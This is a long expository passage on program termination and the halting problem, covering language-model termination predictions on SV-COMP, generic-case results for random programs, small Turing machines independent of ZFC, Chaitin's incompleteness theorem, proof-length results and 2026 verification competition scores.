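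Voting also takes a lot of computation. Sultan and colleagues collected 20 answers per program so that they could repeat the vote with different samples, which came to 46,560 answers from each model. GPT-5 processed about 434 million input tokens. The conventional tools had up to 15 minutes on four processor cores per program. The study did not convert token use and processor time into a common unit, so it cannot show which approach gives more answers for the same money.

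The correct answers to SV-COMP problems are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Sultan and colleagues argue that memorisation is unlikely to explain the results, because the models could describe endless runs in a new format, did worse on longer programs, and did no worse when functions and variables were renamed. This is evidence against simple recall of whole answers, but it is not conclusive, because long programs are also harder to memorise and the renaming test used a different set of problems. New programs would give better evidence. Medley and Manolios generated some for this reason by combining familiar functions, and their models' unexpected failures were on programs of this kind.

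Newer models have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the January scores no longer show what language models can do. Li and colleagues' experiments with later models are not directly comparable because they used fewer and simpler programs, but they required a proof for every answer. With GPT-5.5, Rainfall proved termination for 163 of the 170 terminating programs, at an average cost of 9 cents per program. It proved 160 with Claude Opus 4.7 at 29 cents and 161 with DeepSeek at 1.5 cents, while PROTON proved 148. On problems of this kind, the choice among good models therefore now affects the price more than the result.

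### Which uses need a proof

Medley and Manolios criticise the January study for not requiring proofs of termination, which the competition does not require either. According to Sultan and colleagues, PROTON falls back on "high-confidence" checks when it answers that a program terminates. The scores therefore measure how often answers are right, and a user who receives a single answer cannot tell whether it is wrong.

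For some purposes that is good enough. A programmer looking for bugs can use a prediction to decide which loops to read first, and a prover can use one to choose between looking for a ranking function and looking for an endless run. Terminator raised 65 false alarms when it was tested at 672 program points in Windows drivers. A model that was wrong 2% of the time would raise only about 13 at the same points, and would probably find all or nearly all of the eight confirmed bugs. No experiment has shown that models are this accurate on drivers, some of which are far longer than most of the competition's programs. Even if they were, the programmer would have no guarantee about the other points, whereas Terminator gave one for most of them.

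Software that must never hang needs a guarantee of termination, and so do theorem provers. ACL2, Lean and Rocq require a proof that a function terminates before users can reason about it as an ordinary mathematical function. If a prover relied on a prediction instead, it might accept a function on whole numbers defined by f(n) = f(n) + 1, which calls itself forever. Subtracting f(n) from both sides gives 0 = 1, a contradiction from which the prover could derive any statement.

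## Why are the instances met in practice easier than the worst case?

Every sound tool for an undecidable class leaves infinitely many instances unsettled, yet termination provers and SMT solvers settle most of the questions people give them. One possible explanation is that hard instances are rare, so even a randomly chosen instance is usually easy. Another is that people write programs that work for reasons they understand, and tools can often rediscover those reasons. A third is that users rewrite whatever a tool cannot handle.

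### Random words in groups

In *Generic-case complexity, decision problems in group theory and random walks*, Kapovich, Myasnikov and colleagues (2002) defined a way to measure how hard a problem is on almost all inputs. An algorithm must never give a wrong answer, but it may fail to answer. It solves a problem *generically* within a given time limit if the share of inputs of length at most n that it answers within the limit approaches 100% as n grows. Its behaviour on the other inputs does not count, so an undecidable problem can be generically easy.

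Kapovich and colleagues proved that an algorithm can solve most instances of the word problem for a group that Boone constructed to make that problem undecidable. The algorithm deletes every letter from the word except certain generators and their inverses. This deletion makes all the group's relations trivial, so if the original word equals 1, the remaining letters must cancel completely, as in rss⁻¹r⁻¹. If any letters are left after cancelling, the word does not equal 1. Otherwise the algorithm gives no answer.

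Random words rarely cancel completely. With two generators and their inverses, there are four choices for each new letter, and only one cancels the letter before it. A hundred random letters therefore typically leave about 50 after cancellation, and the chance that they leave none is less than one in a million.

The result is less useful than it sounds, because the algorithm never answers "yes". Kapovich and colleagues also point out that any finitely generated group G is contained in a larger group whose word problem is generically easy. The larger group has two extra generators, a and b, that commute with everything in G but have no other relations. An algorithm can delete all of G's letters and answer "no" whenever the remaining a's and b's don't all cancel. This settles almost every random word in the larger group but provides no information about G.

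### Random Turing machines

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) proved a similar result for Turing machines whose tape is endless in only one direction. Each machine starts on the leftmost square. If it tries to move left from that square, it falls off the tape and the run ends, but this does not count as halting.

One test for halting runs a machine until it halts, falls off the tape or repeats a state, which takes at most n steps for a machine with n states. If the machine repeats a state first, the test returns "unknown". The share of n-state machines with this result approaches zero as n grows.

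The proof treats the machine's head as a random walker. In its first steps, a random machine with many states almost always enters a new state each time. Half of the possible instructions for a new state move the head left and half move it right, so each direction is equally likely. Half of all machines fall off the tape on the first step. A random walker eventually falls off with probability 1, so if there are enough states, nearly every machine falls off before it repeats a state.

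The test's failure rate falls slowly as the number of states grows. A rough calculation from this argument suggests that the test still fails on about one in seven machines with 1,000 states, and that the rate reaches 1% only with tens of millions of states. A more serious limitation is that most of the machines it settles compute nothing of interest before they fall off the tape.

The proof does not work for tapes that are endless in both directions, which Busy Beaver researchers use. It was still unknown whether a similar result holds for them when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen reviewed the subject in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2016). Hamkins and Miasnikov could show only that a simple test settles about 13.5% of large machines of any kind, namely those whose tables contain no instruction to halt.

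### How the encoding changes the answer

Nancy Lynch showed in 1974 that the share of hard programs depends on how a language encodes programs. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++. A SpaciousC++ program runs like ordinary C++ if the first half of its characters are spaces, and otherwise halts at once. Programmers can turn any C++ program into SpaciousC++ by adding spaces, so halting is still undecidable. But almost all long SpaciousC++ programs halt at once, and a tester can recognise them by counting spaces.

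Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler, in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, found a similar contrast in a real language. BF has eight one-character symbols, including square brackets that mark loops. The two encodings differ only in which strings count as programs:

- **Every string counts.** A string with unmatched brackets counts as a program that never halts. Of the 64 strings of two characters, 37 have no unmatched brackets, but fewer than 1% of strings of 100 characters do. A tester that always answers "does not halt" is therefore right about almost all long strings.
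- **Only valid programs count.** BF skips a loop if the current memory cell contains 0, as every cell does at the start. Anyone can therefore put a useless loop in front of a program without changing what it does. If the original has m characters, at least one in 8ᵐ⁺² of the valid programs of any length from m + 2 upwards is a copy of this kind. For any tester, some program does the opposite of what the tester predicts. The tester fails on that program and its copies, so its failure rate cannot approach zero.

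Bienvenu and colleagues proved that failure rates cannot approach zero in any *optimal* language, roughly meaning one where translating programs from any other language adds at most a fixed number of bits. Their proof uses the number of programs of up to n bits that halt. Anyone who knew this number could find out which of those programs halt by running them all until that many had stopped. The number takes about n bits to write down, and no method can shorten it by more than a fixed amount. A tester that failed on only one program in 2ᵈ would give an estimate of the number good enough to save about d bits, so d cannot grow without limit.

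These lower limits on failure rates can be extremely small. For C++ programs without comments, Valmari proves that every tester fails on at least one in 2 × 256ᴸ⁺¹ cases at infinitely many sizes. L is the length of a program that works through all possible testers and does the opposite of what each one predicts. If L is 1,000 characters, the limit is about one in 10²⁴¹¹, so the theorem is compatible with a tester that nobody would ever see fail.

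Results about random programs therefore explain little about practical success, because the code people write is very different from a random string. When these results show that halting is easy to decide, it is also usually because most of the random programs are trivial.

### Programs that stop early or never

In *Most Programs Stop Quickly or Never Halt*, Calude and Stay try to make precise the intuition that a program that has already run for a long time will probably never stop. They choose both a program and a running time at random, and assume that an algorithm can calculate the probability of each running time. For any k, one can then calculate a time T such that a program still running at T has a probability below 1 in 2ᵏ of halting later. But this result follows mostly from the assumed probabilities, because they add up to 1, which makes very long running times unlikely whatever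 the programs do.

Another of their results does not need this assumption. If an N-bit program halts after t steps, then "the number of steps this program takes" is a description of t that needs little more than N bits. Most numbers far above 2²ᴺ have no description that short, so a program that runs that long can halt only at unusual times. Many programs could still halt late, because they could halt at the same unusual times.

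Bienvenu and colleagues counted programs instead of times. Waiting until at most one program in 2ᵏ is still running but will eventually halt takes roughly as long as running the slowest halting program of k bits. That time is a version of the Busy Beaver function, so it grows faster than any computable function of k.

Waiting is not a practical way to settle famous conjectures either. On one simple machine, a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture is 3,484 bits long. It would have to run for more than 10²⁰⁹⁷ steps before Calude and Stay's result about unusual times applied. They warn that the choice of machine can distort the result, since a machine could have the whole search built in as a one-bit program.

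### Programs written for a reason

A programmer who writes a loop usually expects it to stop and has some idea why. However, *Generating Asymptotically Non-Terminating Initial Values for Linear Programs* (2014) tested sets of 500 randomly generated loops with linear updates, and the share that always stopped approached zero as the number of variables grew. By contrast, about two-thirds of the programs in SV-COMP 2025's termination problems always stop, and many of the others are included to test whether tools can detect endless runs.

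If programmers usually have simple reasons for expecting their loops to stop, simple checks should work on much of their code. *Sub-Turing Islands in the Wild* (2019) tried one such check on Android apps containing 627,423 loops. The check simplifies a loop and then tests whether it has a form that always stops. It proved that a large number of the loops stop, even though it does not handle loops that contain other loops.

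Terminator's results on Windows drivers also support this explanation, since simple partial ranking functions were enough to prove termination at most of the points it checked. Even the linked-list loops that caused most of its false alarms stop for a simple reason that a programmer would see at once.

The proof for a whole program can be long even when the reasoning about each loop is simple. Astrée's invariant for flight-control software was enormous, but it consisted largely of simple facts about one or two variables. Tools can often find such facts separately. *Loop-Based Slicing and Input-Driven Concretization* (2026) takes this approach to termination. Its tool, FocusTNT, makes a separate version of the program for each loop and, where it can, removes code that does not affect whether that loop stops.

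The evidence is indirect, because researchers have no agreed definition of a program that a person would write. It is also hard to tell how much of the simplicity comes from programmers' original intentions and how much from later changes made to satisfy a tool.

### Users who adapt

Programmers may make queries much easier for a solver by adapting their proofs to it. On queries from finished projects in the verification language F\*, the SMT solver Z3 did far better than solvers the programmers had not used. Some of the gap may be due to Z3 being a better solver, but the programmers had also rewritten their proofs until Z3 accepted them.

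Adaptation can make even the Collatz loop easy to prove terminating:

```
steps := 0
while n > 1 and steps < 1000000:
    if n is even:
        n := n / 2
    else:
        n := 3 * n + 1
    steps := steps + 1
```

The quantity 1,000,000 − steps falls on every pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop stops for every starting number. This does not solve the Collatz problem, because the loop may stop before n reaches 1. But many programs only need to stop, and can report an error if they reach the limit. Compilers limit their type checkers in the same way.

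Programmers adapting their code to the tools cannot explain every success. Terminator was new, so the developers of the Windows drivers had not written them to suit it. For ordinary software, the most plausible explanation is that most code is easy to analyse because programmers write it with a reason in mind for why it works, and that adaptation deals with many of the remaining cases.

### Where the ease ends

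If this explanation is right, tools should struggle with programs written to hide how they work. An obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to understand, can insert an endless loop that runs only if x² = 4k + 3. No whole numbers satisfy this equation, so the program behaves as before, but an analyser that cannot prove this must allow for the loop running. An attacker can also keep changing malicious code until a known analyser fails on it. The analyser's developers can add a rule for each trick they discover, but attackers can then look for another.

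A programmer can also write a hard program without any attempt to hide its purpose:

```
read x, y, z
if x³ + y³ + z³ = 114:
    loop forever
```

If x, y and z can be integers of any size, this program stops on every input exactly when 114 is not a sum of three cubes, and whether it is remains an open question. The program is short and easy to understand, but its author does not know whether it always stops, and so has no argument for termination that a tool could rediscover.

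Nobody wrote the small Turing machines studied in Busy Beaver research. Most are easy because they soon start repeating themselves, but a few, such as Antihydra, behave in complicated ways. The only known reason to expect Antihydra to run forever is a statistical argument, which a prover cannot turn into a proof.

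## What do stronger axioms add to a reasoner?

A prover may fail on Antihydra because it lacks time, a good idea, or strong enough axioms. If "Antihydra never halts" is true but independent of ZFC, no search for a proof in ZFC will succeed, though a stronger system might settle the question. Stronger axioms can also give shorter proofs of theorems that weaker axioms already prove. Nobody knows whether the statement about Antihydra is independent of ZFC, but people have built other Turing machines for which ZFC cannot settle whether they halt.

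### Turing machines that ZFC cannot settle

The machine that Shiraishi encoded in a quantum system searches for a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this search never ends, because it would then prove its own consistency.

If a Turing machine with n states can run this search, ZFC cannot determine S(n) either. Suppose ZFC proved that S(n) is some number m. It could also prove that the machine is still running after m steps, since a proof can write out each step of the run. Together, these results would imply that the machine never halts, so ZFC would have proved its own consistency.

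The reverse argument, which BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits to Oscar Cunningham, shows how strong a single number can be as an axiom. Adding the true value of S(n) as an axiom to Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, gives a system that can prove the machine is still running after S(n) steps. The system can therefore prove that the machine never halts, and so that ZFC is consistent.

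Yedidia (2015) described such a machine with 340,943 states in a thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) reduced the count to 7,910 states in a paper with the same title. The table shows some later records.

| Date | States | Found by | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Yedidia and Aaronson | Relies on a result with no published proof |
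| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear | Written proof by Johannes Riebel in 2023 |
| August 2024 | 636 | Rohan Ridenour | No formal proof |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade | No formal proof |
| 30 September 2026 | 256 | Mira, with GPT-6 Astra | Formal proof unfinished at the time |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT | Checked in Rocq |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT | Checked in Rocq |
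| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | Checked in Rocq |

Mira, a Twitter user, announced machines with 387, 314 and 256 states in the last nine days of September. Language models also helped write all three Rocq proofs. These proofs removed a doubt, since Ligocki and House had found the 432-state machine believable but warned that nobody had formally checked it for bugs.

A machine can use fewer states if it searches for a contradiction in a simpler system than ZFC. Wade's machine omits two of the ZFC axioms, regularity and choice. House explains that if ZFC contains a contradiction, so does this simpler system. Every statement in the proof of that contradiction can be translated into one about a restricted collection of sets, for which the other axioms prove the missing ones. The translated proof then gives a contradiction in the simpler system. Glazer's machine uses a system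 that, according to theHigherGeometer, seems to have just one pattern of axioms.

Peano arithmetic is weaker than ZFC, so it cannot settle the 215-state machine either. It also cannot settle the smaller 192-state machine that tests New Foundations, because that theory is stronger than Peano arithmetic too. In February 2026, House published a 493-state machine that ZFC cannot settle even with an added axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

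ZFC can prove the value of S(5), so the first value it cannot prove lies between S(6) and S(215). Aaronson conjectured that ZFC cannot determine S(20) and that Peano arithmetic cannot determine S(10). Nobody has proved either conjecture. A 20-state machine is probably too small to search through proofs, so logicians would need a different method to show that ZFC cannot determine S(20).

### Chaitin's theorem

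In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a limit on what any axiom system can prove about the information in strings of bits. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. Most strings have no such short program. There are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be printed by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

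Chaitin's theorem applies to every consistent axiom system that includes elementary arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. For each such system there is a bound, and the system cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds it. *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem* (Raatikainen, 1998) gives a similar proof.

1. Write a program that goes through all proofs in the system until it finds one showing that some string has complexity above 11,000. The program then prints that string.
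2. Suppose that the axioms and the proof checker take up 10,000 bits of this program. The number 11,000 takes another 14, so the program has 10,014 bits.
3. If the program ever finds such a proof, it prints a string s. A program of 10,014 bits has then printed s, so the complexity of s is at most 10,014.
4. The system can follow this run step by step, so it also proves that the complexity of s is at most 10,014. It has now proved two contradictory statements.
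5. A consistent system therefore never proves that a string has complexity above 11,000.

Suppose we toss a coin 20,000 times and write down the results as bits. The chance that some program of 11,000 bits or fewer prints this string is less than 1 in 10²⁷⁰⁰. So the string's complexity is almost certainly above 11,000 bits, but the system cannot prove it.

*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) points out that an algorithm can calculate a valid bound from any suitable axioms, but no algorithm can always produce a string that exceeds it. The paper contrasts this with Gödel's theorem, whose proof constructs an unprovable statement.

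### The halting probability

Chaitin also defined a number, Ω, that contains the answers to all halting questions in a very compact form. Suppose a computer chooses each bit of its program by tossing a coin, and no complete program is the beginning of another. Ω is the probability that the program halts. The probability of choosing a given program of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ, so Ω is the sum of 2⁻ᵏ over all programs that halt.

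Anyone who knew the first n bits of Ω could determine which programs of up to n bits halt:

1. Run all programs side by side. Whenever a program of k bits halts, add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total, which approaches Ω from below.
2. Wait until the total reaches the number given by the first n bits of Ω. From then on, it can rise by less than 2⁻ⁿ.
3. If another program of at most n bits halted later, it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ and push the total above Ω. So any of these programs that is still running will run for ever.

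Suppose a toy language has only the programs 0, 10 and 11, and that 0 and 11 halt. Then Ω is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Once 0 and 11 have halted, the total has reached Ω, so 10 will never halt. For a real language, the wait in step 2 would be far too long to be practical.

An axiom stating the first n bits of Ω is therefore enough to settle halting for every program of up to n bits. A much shorter set of axioms would not be enough. Suppose m bits of axioms settled all these cases. A program containing those axioms could find out which programs of up to n bits halt, run them, and print the first string that none of them prints. That string has complexity above n, so the program that prints it must be longer than n bits. Apart from the axioms, the program contains only a proof checker of fixed length and the number n, so m cannot be much smaller than n.

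In *The Limits of Mathematics*, Chaitin calculated exact figures for one programming language. An axiom system of N bits cannot prove that a string has complexity above N + 2,359, and cannot determine more than N + 7,581 bits of Ω.

A reasoner, however ingenious, needs about a million bits of axioms to settle halting for all programs of up to a million bits. But almost nobody wants to settle all of them, and the theorem does not establish how many bits a reasoner needs for the programs people care about.

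### Does Chaitin's bound measure strength?

Chaitin thought these results explained why axioms leave some truths unproved. In *Gödel's Theorem and Information* (1982), he argued that a theorem cannot follow from axioms that contain less information than it does. Raatikainen quotes the paper's comparison that "ten pounds of axioms" cannot yield "a twenty-pound theorem". On this view, a reasoner with a higher bound is stronger.

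van Lambalgen (1989), in *Algorithmic information theory*, disputed this. Raatikainen reports one of the main objections: between Peano arithmetic and ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, lies an infinite series of ever stronger systems that all have the same bound. At the time, nobody even knew whether the bound for ZF was higher than the bound for Peano arithmetic.

Raatikainen also showed that the bound depends on how programs are numbered. The complexity of a string can be defined as the number of the first program that prints it. Program 0 can be one that searches for a ZFC proof that some string has complexity above 0, then prints that string. If the search succeeded, the printed string would have complexity 0, contradicting the proof. So if ZFC proves nothing false, the search fails. With this numbering, the bound is 0 for ZFC and every weaker system, so it can't be used to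 tell them apart.

The same is true of Ω. Raatikainen's *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability* (2000) describes numberings for which a given system can determine as many digits of Ω as one likes. However, Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC cannot determine a single bit of Ω, and Calude extended the construction in *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness* (2002).

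These numberings are contrived. An ordinary programming language would not give a bound of 0, but the bound can still be misleading. Peano arithmetic with the first million bits of Ω added as an axiom can prove that ZFC is consistent, since the table of the 215-state machine takes only about 4,300 bits. This theory also has a far higher bound than ZFC, whose axioms are short. Yet it cannot prove the Paris–Harrington theorem, a variant of Ramsey's theorem about finite sets that ZFC proves easily. Raatikainen notes that even adding every true statement of the form "this program never halts" to Peano arithmetic would not be enough to prove it.

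In *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?*, Calude and Jürgensen defend Chaitin's idea with a different measure of complexity, which does not depend on how statements are numbered. By this measure, the theorems of a sound system cannot be much more complex than the system itself. They also prove that as statements get longer, the probability that a true one is provable approaches zero. As with the results about random programs, however, we can infer little from this about the questions people ask.

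### Consistency strength and ordinals

Logicians usually compare systems by *consistency strength*. One system is stronger than another if it can prove the other consistent, as ZFC can for Peano arithmetic. To go beyond ZFC, logicians often add *inaccessible cardinals*, infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. If one exists, the sets below that size satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so ZFC is consistent.

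A second measure, closely related to ranking functions, is a system's *proof-theoretic ordinal*. This is roughly the length of the shortest natural well-founded order that the system cannot prove to be well-founded. A loop that Reuben Goodstein described in 1944 shows why this ordinal matters for termination.

1. Write the starting number in terms of powers of 2. For example, 4 is 2².
2. Replace every 2 with 3, including in the exponents, and subtract 1. This gives 3³ − 1 = 26, which is 2·3² + 2·3 + 2.
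3. Replace every 3 with 4 and subtract 1, which gives 41. Then replace every 4 with 5 and subtract 1, which gives 60, and so on. Stop on reaching 0.

The numbers rise for an extremely long time, but the loop stops after more than 10^121,000,000 passes. It stops because the coefficients from 26 onwards fall in lexicographic order, starting with (2, 2, 2), (2, 2, 1), (2, 2, 0) and (2, 1, 5). Larger starting numbers need a longer order, because their exponents contain further exponents. An order that works for every starting number has length ε₀, the proof-theoretic ordinal of Peano arithmetic. ZFC can prove that the loop stops for every starting number, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that Peano arithmetic cannot.

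Consistency strength and ordinals sometimes rank systems differently. Adding the axiom "ZFC is consistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a system with greater consistency strength than ZFC, but its ordinal is still ε₀, and it still cannot prove that Goodstein's loop stops from every starting number. Consistency strength therefore better indicates which single runs a system can prove endless, while ordinals better indicate which programs it can prove to stop on all inputs. Logicians mostly compare set theories by consistency strength because ordinals are hard to calculate for strong systems.

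### Shorter proofs

Stronger axioms can also enormously shorten the proofs of some statements that weaker axioms already prove, as Gödel announced in 1936. One example is the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this statement with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols."

The statement "This statement has no proof in Peano arithmetic of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols" is true if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If there were such a proof, the statement would be false, and Peano arithmetic could show this by checking the proof. It would then prove both the statement and its opposite. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can prove the statement by checking every string of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, but any proof must be at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols long. Adding the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent turns the argument above into a proof of manageable length.

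In 1971 Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski used undecidability to show that adding any new axiom makes some proofs much shorter. Let F be a consistent system that includes arithmetic, and let A be an axiom that F cannot prove. Then for every computable function f, F can prove some statement that has a proof of length n in F with A, but no proof of length f(n) or less in F alone.

1. For any statement X, the statement "A or X" follows at once from A. With A, it therefore has a proof not much longer than X.
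2. If F alone can prove "A or X", it has a proof within a length that we can calculate. A program could try every proof up to that length, and so decide whether F proves "A or X".
3. F proves "A or X" exactly when X follows from F together with "not A". The program would therefore decide what follows from F and "not A".
4. That system is consistent and includes arithmetic, and no algorithm can decide what follows from such a system. So f cannot exist.

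Therefore, no computable function bounds how much a new axiom A can shorten proofs. But the statements used to prove this have the form "A or X", which few people would want to prove without A. The theorem does not show how much a new axiom would shorten useful proofs.

### Adding axioms step by step

A sound system can be extended with a true axiom it lacks, the statement that it is consistent. In his 1939 thesis, Alan Turing studied what happens when we keep adding such axioms. We start with Peano arithmetic, add the axiom that it is consistent, then add the axiom that the resulting system is consistent, and so on. After infinitely many steps, we combine all the systems into one and add the axiom that this combined system is consistent.

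Turing proved that if a program p never halts, some progression of this kind proves that fact just after the first infinite stage. The proof depends on how the axioms are listed. A program adds the usual axioms one by one while running p. If p ever halts, the program adds the axiom that the system it is listing is consistent. That system would then prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent. The next stage adds the axiom that the system is consistent, which implies that p never halts.

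This does not help anyone who wants to know whether p halts. To trust the last axiom, we must know that the list is the usual one, and it is the usual one only if p never halts. Aaronson makes the same point in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, in reply to a reader who asked whether larger infinite ordinals would let us prove more Busy Beaver values. He answered that they would, but that the Turing machines that define the ordinals could "cheat" by containing the values.

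In 1962 Solomon Feferman used a stronger kind of axiom, under which a statement is true of all numbers if the previous system proves it for each number separately. He showed that suitable progressions of these systems prove every true statement of arithmetic. But choosing a suitable progression requires knowing that a program describes a well-founded order, and deciding that in general is harder than the halting problem.

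If we instead add axioms by a fixed mechanical rule, Gödel's theorem still applies to the whole collection, because a single program can list every axiom the rule ever adds. A termination tool that repairs its own gaps has the same limitation.

Mathematicians judge new axioms by their consequences and by whether anyone has found a contradiction. This method can miss an inconsistency. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen proved that ZFC contradicts a very strong axiom that William Reinhardt had proposed a few years earlier. A reasoner that had added this axiom to ZFC could have proved, for any program, both that it halts and that it doesn't.

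### How often verification needs strong axioms

Users of proof assistants already have very strong axioms. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) shows that Lean and ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Any claim about whether a program halts can be written as such a statement. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (Carneiro, 2026) shows that Lean can prove ZF consistent even when all its axioms are replaced with just the principle that every statement is true or false.

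Verification rarely seems to need this strength. Rocq's logic is also stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki, the proof of S(5) uses no technique that ZF lacks. In September 2026, BusyBeaverWiki recorded a Rocq proof about a six-state machine. The proof needed no new axioms because it avoided the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, an established result in number theory. Assuming the theorem as an axiom would have saved the work of formalising its proof, but would not have taken the argument beyond ordinary mathematics.

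Termination provers mostly use ranking functions whose values are whole numbers or short lists of whole numbers in lexicographic order. Peano arithmetic can prove that each of these orders is well-founded, and they are all far shorter than ε₀.

This evidence comes mainly from successes, and programs that need strong axioms would be among the failures. But many failures have more ordinary causes. The linked-list loops that Terminator failed on stop because the list runs out. When an SMT solver fails on a query but proves a copy with different variable names, the axioms were clearly sufficient. No survey has counted how many failures, if any, are due to missing axioms.

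One exception is verifying proof checkers. By Gödel's second theorem, proving that Lean's logic is consistent requires axioms that Lean does not have.

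## How much room do today's failures leave for a stronger reasoner?

A timeout shows only that a particular solver found no answer within a particular time limit. Another solver might answer in a second, or no method might ever work. The *headroom* in a set of instances is the share that current methods don't settle but a stronger reasoner could. Estimating it requires working out why solvers fail.

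### Four reasons for failure

| Why the instance is unsettled | Example | What greater ability could do |
|---|---|---|
| A short proof exists, but the search misses it | An SMT query that Z3 proves only after someone renames a variable | Find the proof |
| Every proof is very long | Presentations of the trivial group that need enormous numbers of Andrews–Curtis moves | Find a stronger method or axiom that allows a shorter proof |
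| Accepted axioms do not settle it | Whether the 215-state machine that tests ZFC halts | Suggest new axioms, which people would then have to judge |
| An algorithm can decide it, but takes too long | Whether a program with a kilobyte of memory halts | Find a faster method, if there is one |

The length of a proof depends on the rules for writing it. Suppose a SAT solver has to put 31 letters into 30 boxes, with at most one letter in each. The clauses it learns while showing this is impossible amount to a resolution proof, and Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest such proof grows exponentially with the number of boxes. A person can prove that the task is impossible in one line by counting, and a reasoner that noticed this argument would find the problem easy.

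A short proof can take a lot of computation to find. For example, a program might read two whole numbers above 1 and crash if their product is a certain 600-digit number. Two numbers with that product would prove that the program can crash, but finding them means factoring the 600-digit number, which no known method can do in a reasonable time on ordinary computers. A stronger reasoner would help only if a much faster method exists.

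A time-out looks the same in all these cases. But if another tool solves the instance within the same time limit, the first tool must have missed a proof that was within reach. The *virtual best solver* is an imagined tool that solves every instance solved by at least one competitor. If it solves 50 more instances than the best single tool, then that tool missed at least 50 such proofs.

### Results for C programs

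*Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a competition with 36,402 tasks about C programs. Each tool had up to 15 minutes of processor time per task. The table shows how many tasks the winner of each category settled. Where the rules required a separate tool to confirm an answer's witness, the table counts only confirmed answers.

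| Question or type of program | Tasks | Winner | Settled | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 3,834 | 92% |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 1,780 | 83% |
| Integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 6,700 | 82% |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 2,513 | 80% |
| Reachability of an error | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 8,053 | 56% |
| Software systems, such as drivers | 4,394 | Mopsa | 1,920 | 44% |

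On termination, PROTON also gave the right answer for 162 tasks where no validator confirmed its witness. That leaves 204 tasks, just under 10%, that it did not answer correctly. The virtual best solver settles at least the 83% that PROTON settled, so a stronger reasoner could add at most 17% of the termination tasks.

Failures on reachability leave more room. SV-COMP's score tables divide this category into 14 groups of tasks, and different tools do best in different groups. A correct answer earns two points if the program is safe and one if it has an error, so a score implies a minimum number of correct answers. Adding up these minimums for the best tool in each group gives 9,618 tasks, so the virtual best solver settles at least 67%. Other tools could therefore settle at least 1,565 of the tasks that CPAchecker failed on. The true figure is probably higher, since tools also succeed on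 different tasks within a group. The raw data, which Beyer and Strejček (2026) published as *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)*, would give the exact figure.

The organisers also run old tools whose developers no longer take part, so tools from different years can be compared on the same tasks. One of them, VeriAbsL, scored 14,404 points on reachability, but old tools cannot win, so CPAchecker won the category with 12,866. VeriAbsL's largest lead was on programs with arrays, where it scored 449 out of a possible 741 points, CPAchecker scored 59, and the best current tool scored 215. Current tools are thus missing many array proofs that an older tool can find.

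Termination shows the opposite pattern. The best old tool, 2LS, scored 1,607 points, less than half of PROTON's 3,368. PROTON may have levelled off. It earned about 90% of the possible points in both 2025 and 2026, though the two years used different sets of tasks.

The worst results were on Intel's TDX module, software that protects virtual machines on shared servers, where the best score was 71 points out of 1,014. Weak axioms cannot explain most of these failures, because 658 of the 836 programs contain an error, and a run that reaches the error proves that it exists. Reasoning may not be the main obstacle either, as some of the room for improvement may be ordinary engineering work. Many tools scored exactly zero, and the organisers had just introduced a function that fills a block of memory with arbitrary values, which they want more tools to support.

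### Termination provers: stalls and a jump

*termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) summarises that year's competition for termination provers. It reports no progress in logic programming or in three categories of term rewriting, and a single new proof for C programs.

Integer transition systems model programs as jumps that change whole-number variables. On these, the tool Golem settled 459 more examples than before, and two others improved by about 50 each. But all the tools together produced only five new proofs, one of which was Golem's. Almost all of Golem's improvement was on examples that other tools could already settle. The top four tools finished within 25 points of one another.

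The examples that remain unsolved may be very hard, or the tools may share blind spots. Results for string rewriting show that the second explanation is sometimes right. The question there is whether a system of rules such as "replace ab with ba" must eventually stop. A tool called MnM found 131 new proofs, while three others found nine, four and three. All of these proofs were for examples that Reinis Cirpons had submitted the year before.

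Within a year, one program solved most of a set of problems that had looked hard. This does not show that older examples would be as easy to solve, since developers had already spent years on those.

Jörg Endrullis contributed 30 new rewriting systems designed to run forever without looping. In rewriting, a loop is a run in which a string or expression turns into something that contains a copy of the original. A system can avoid this and still run forever, for instance by adding letters between two end markers. At least 22 of the 30 were not solved by any tool. The tools also found that, contrary to their design, four of the systems had loops and one always stops.

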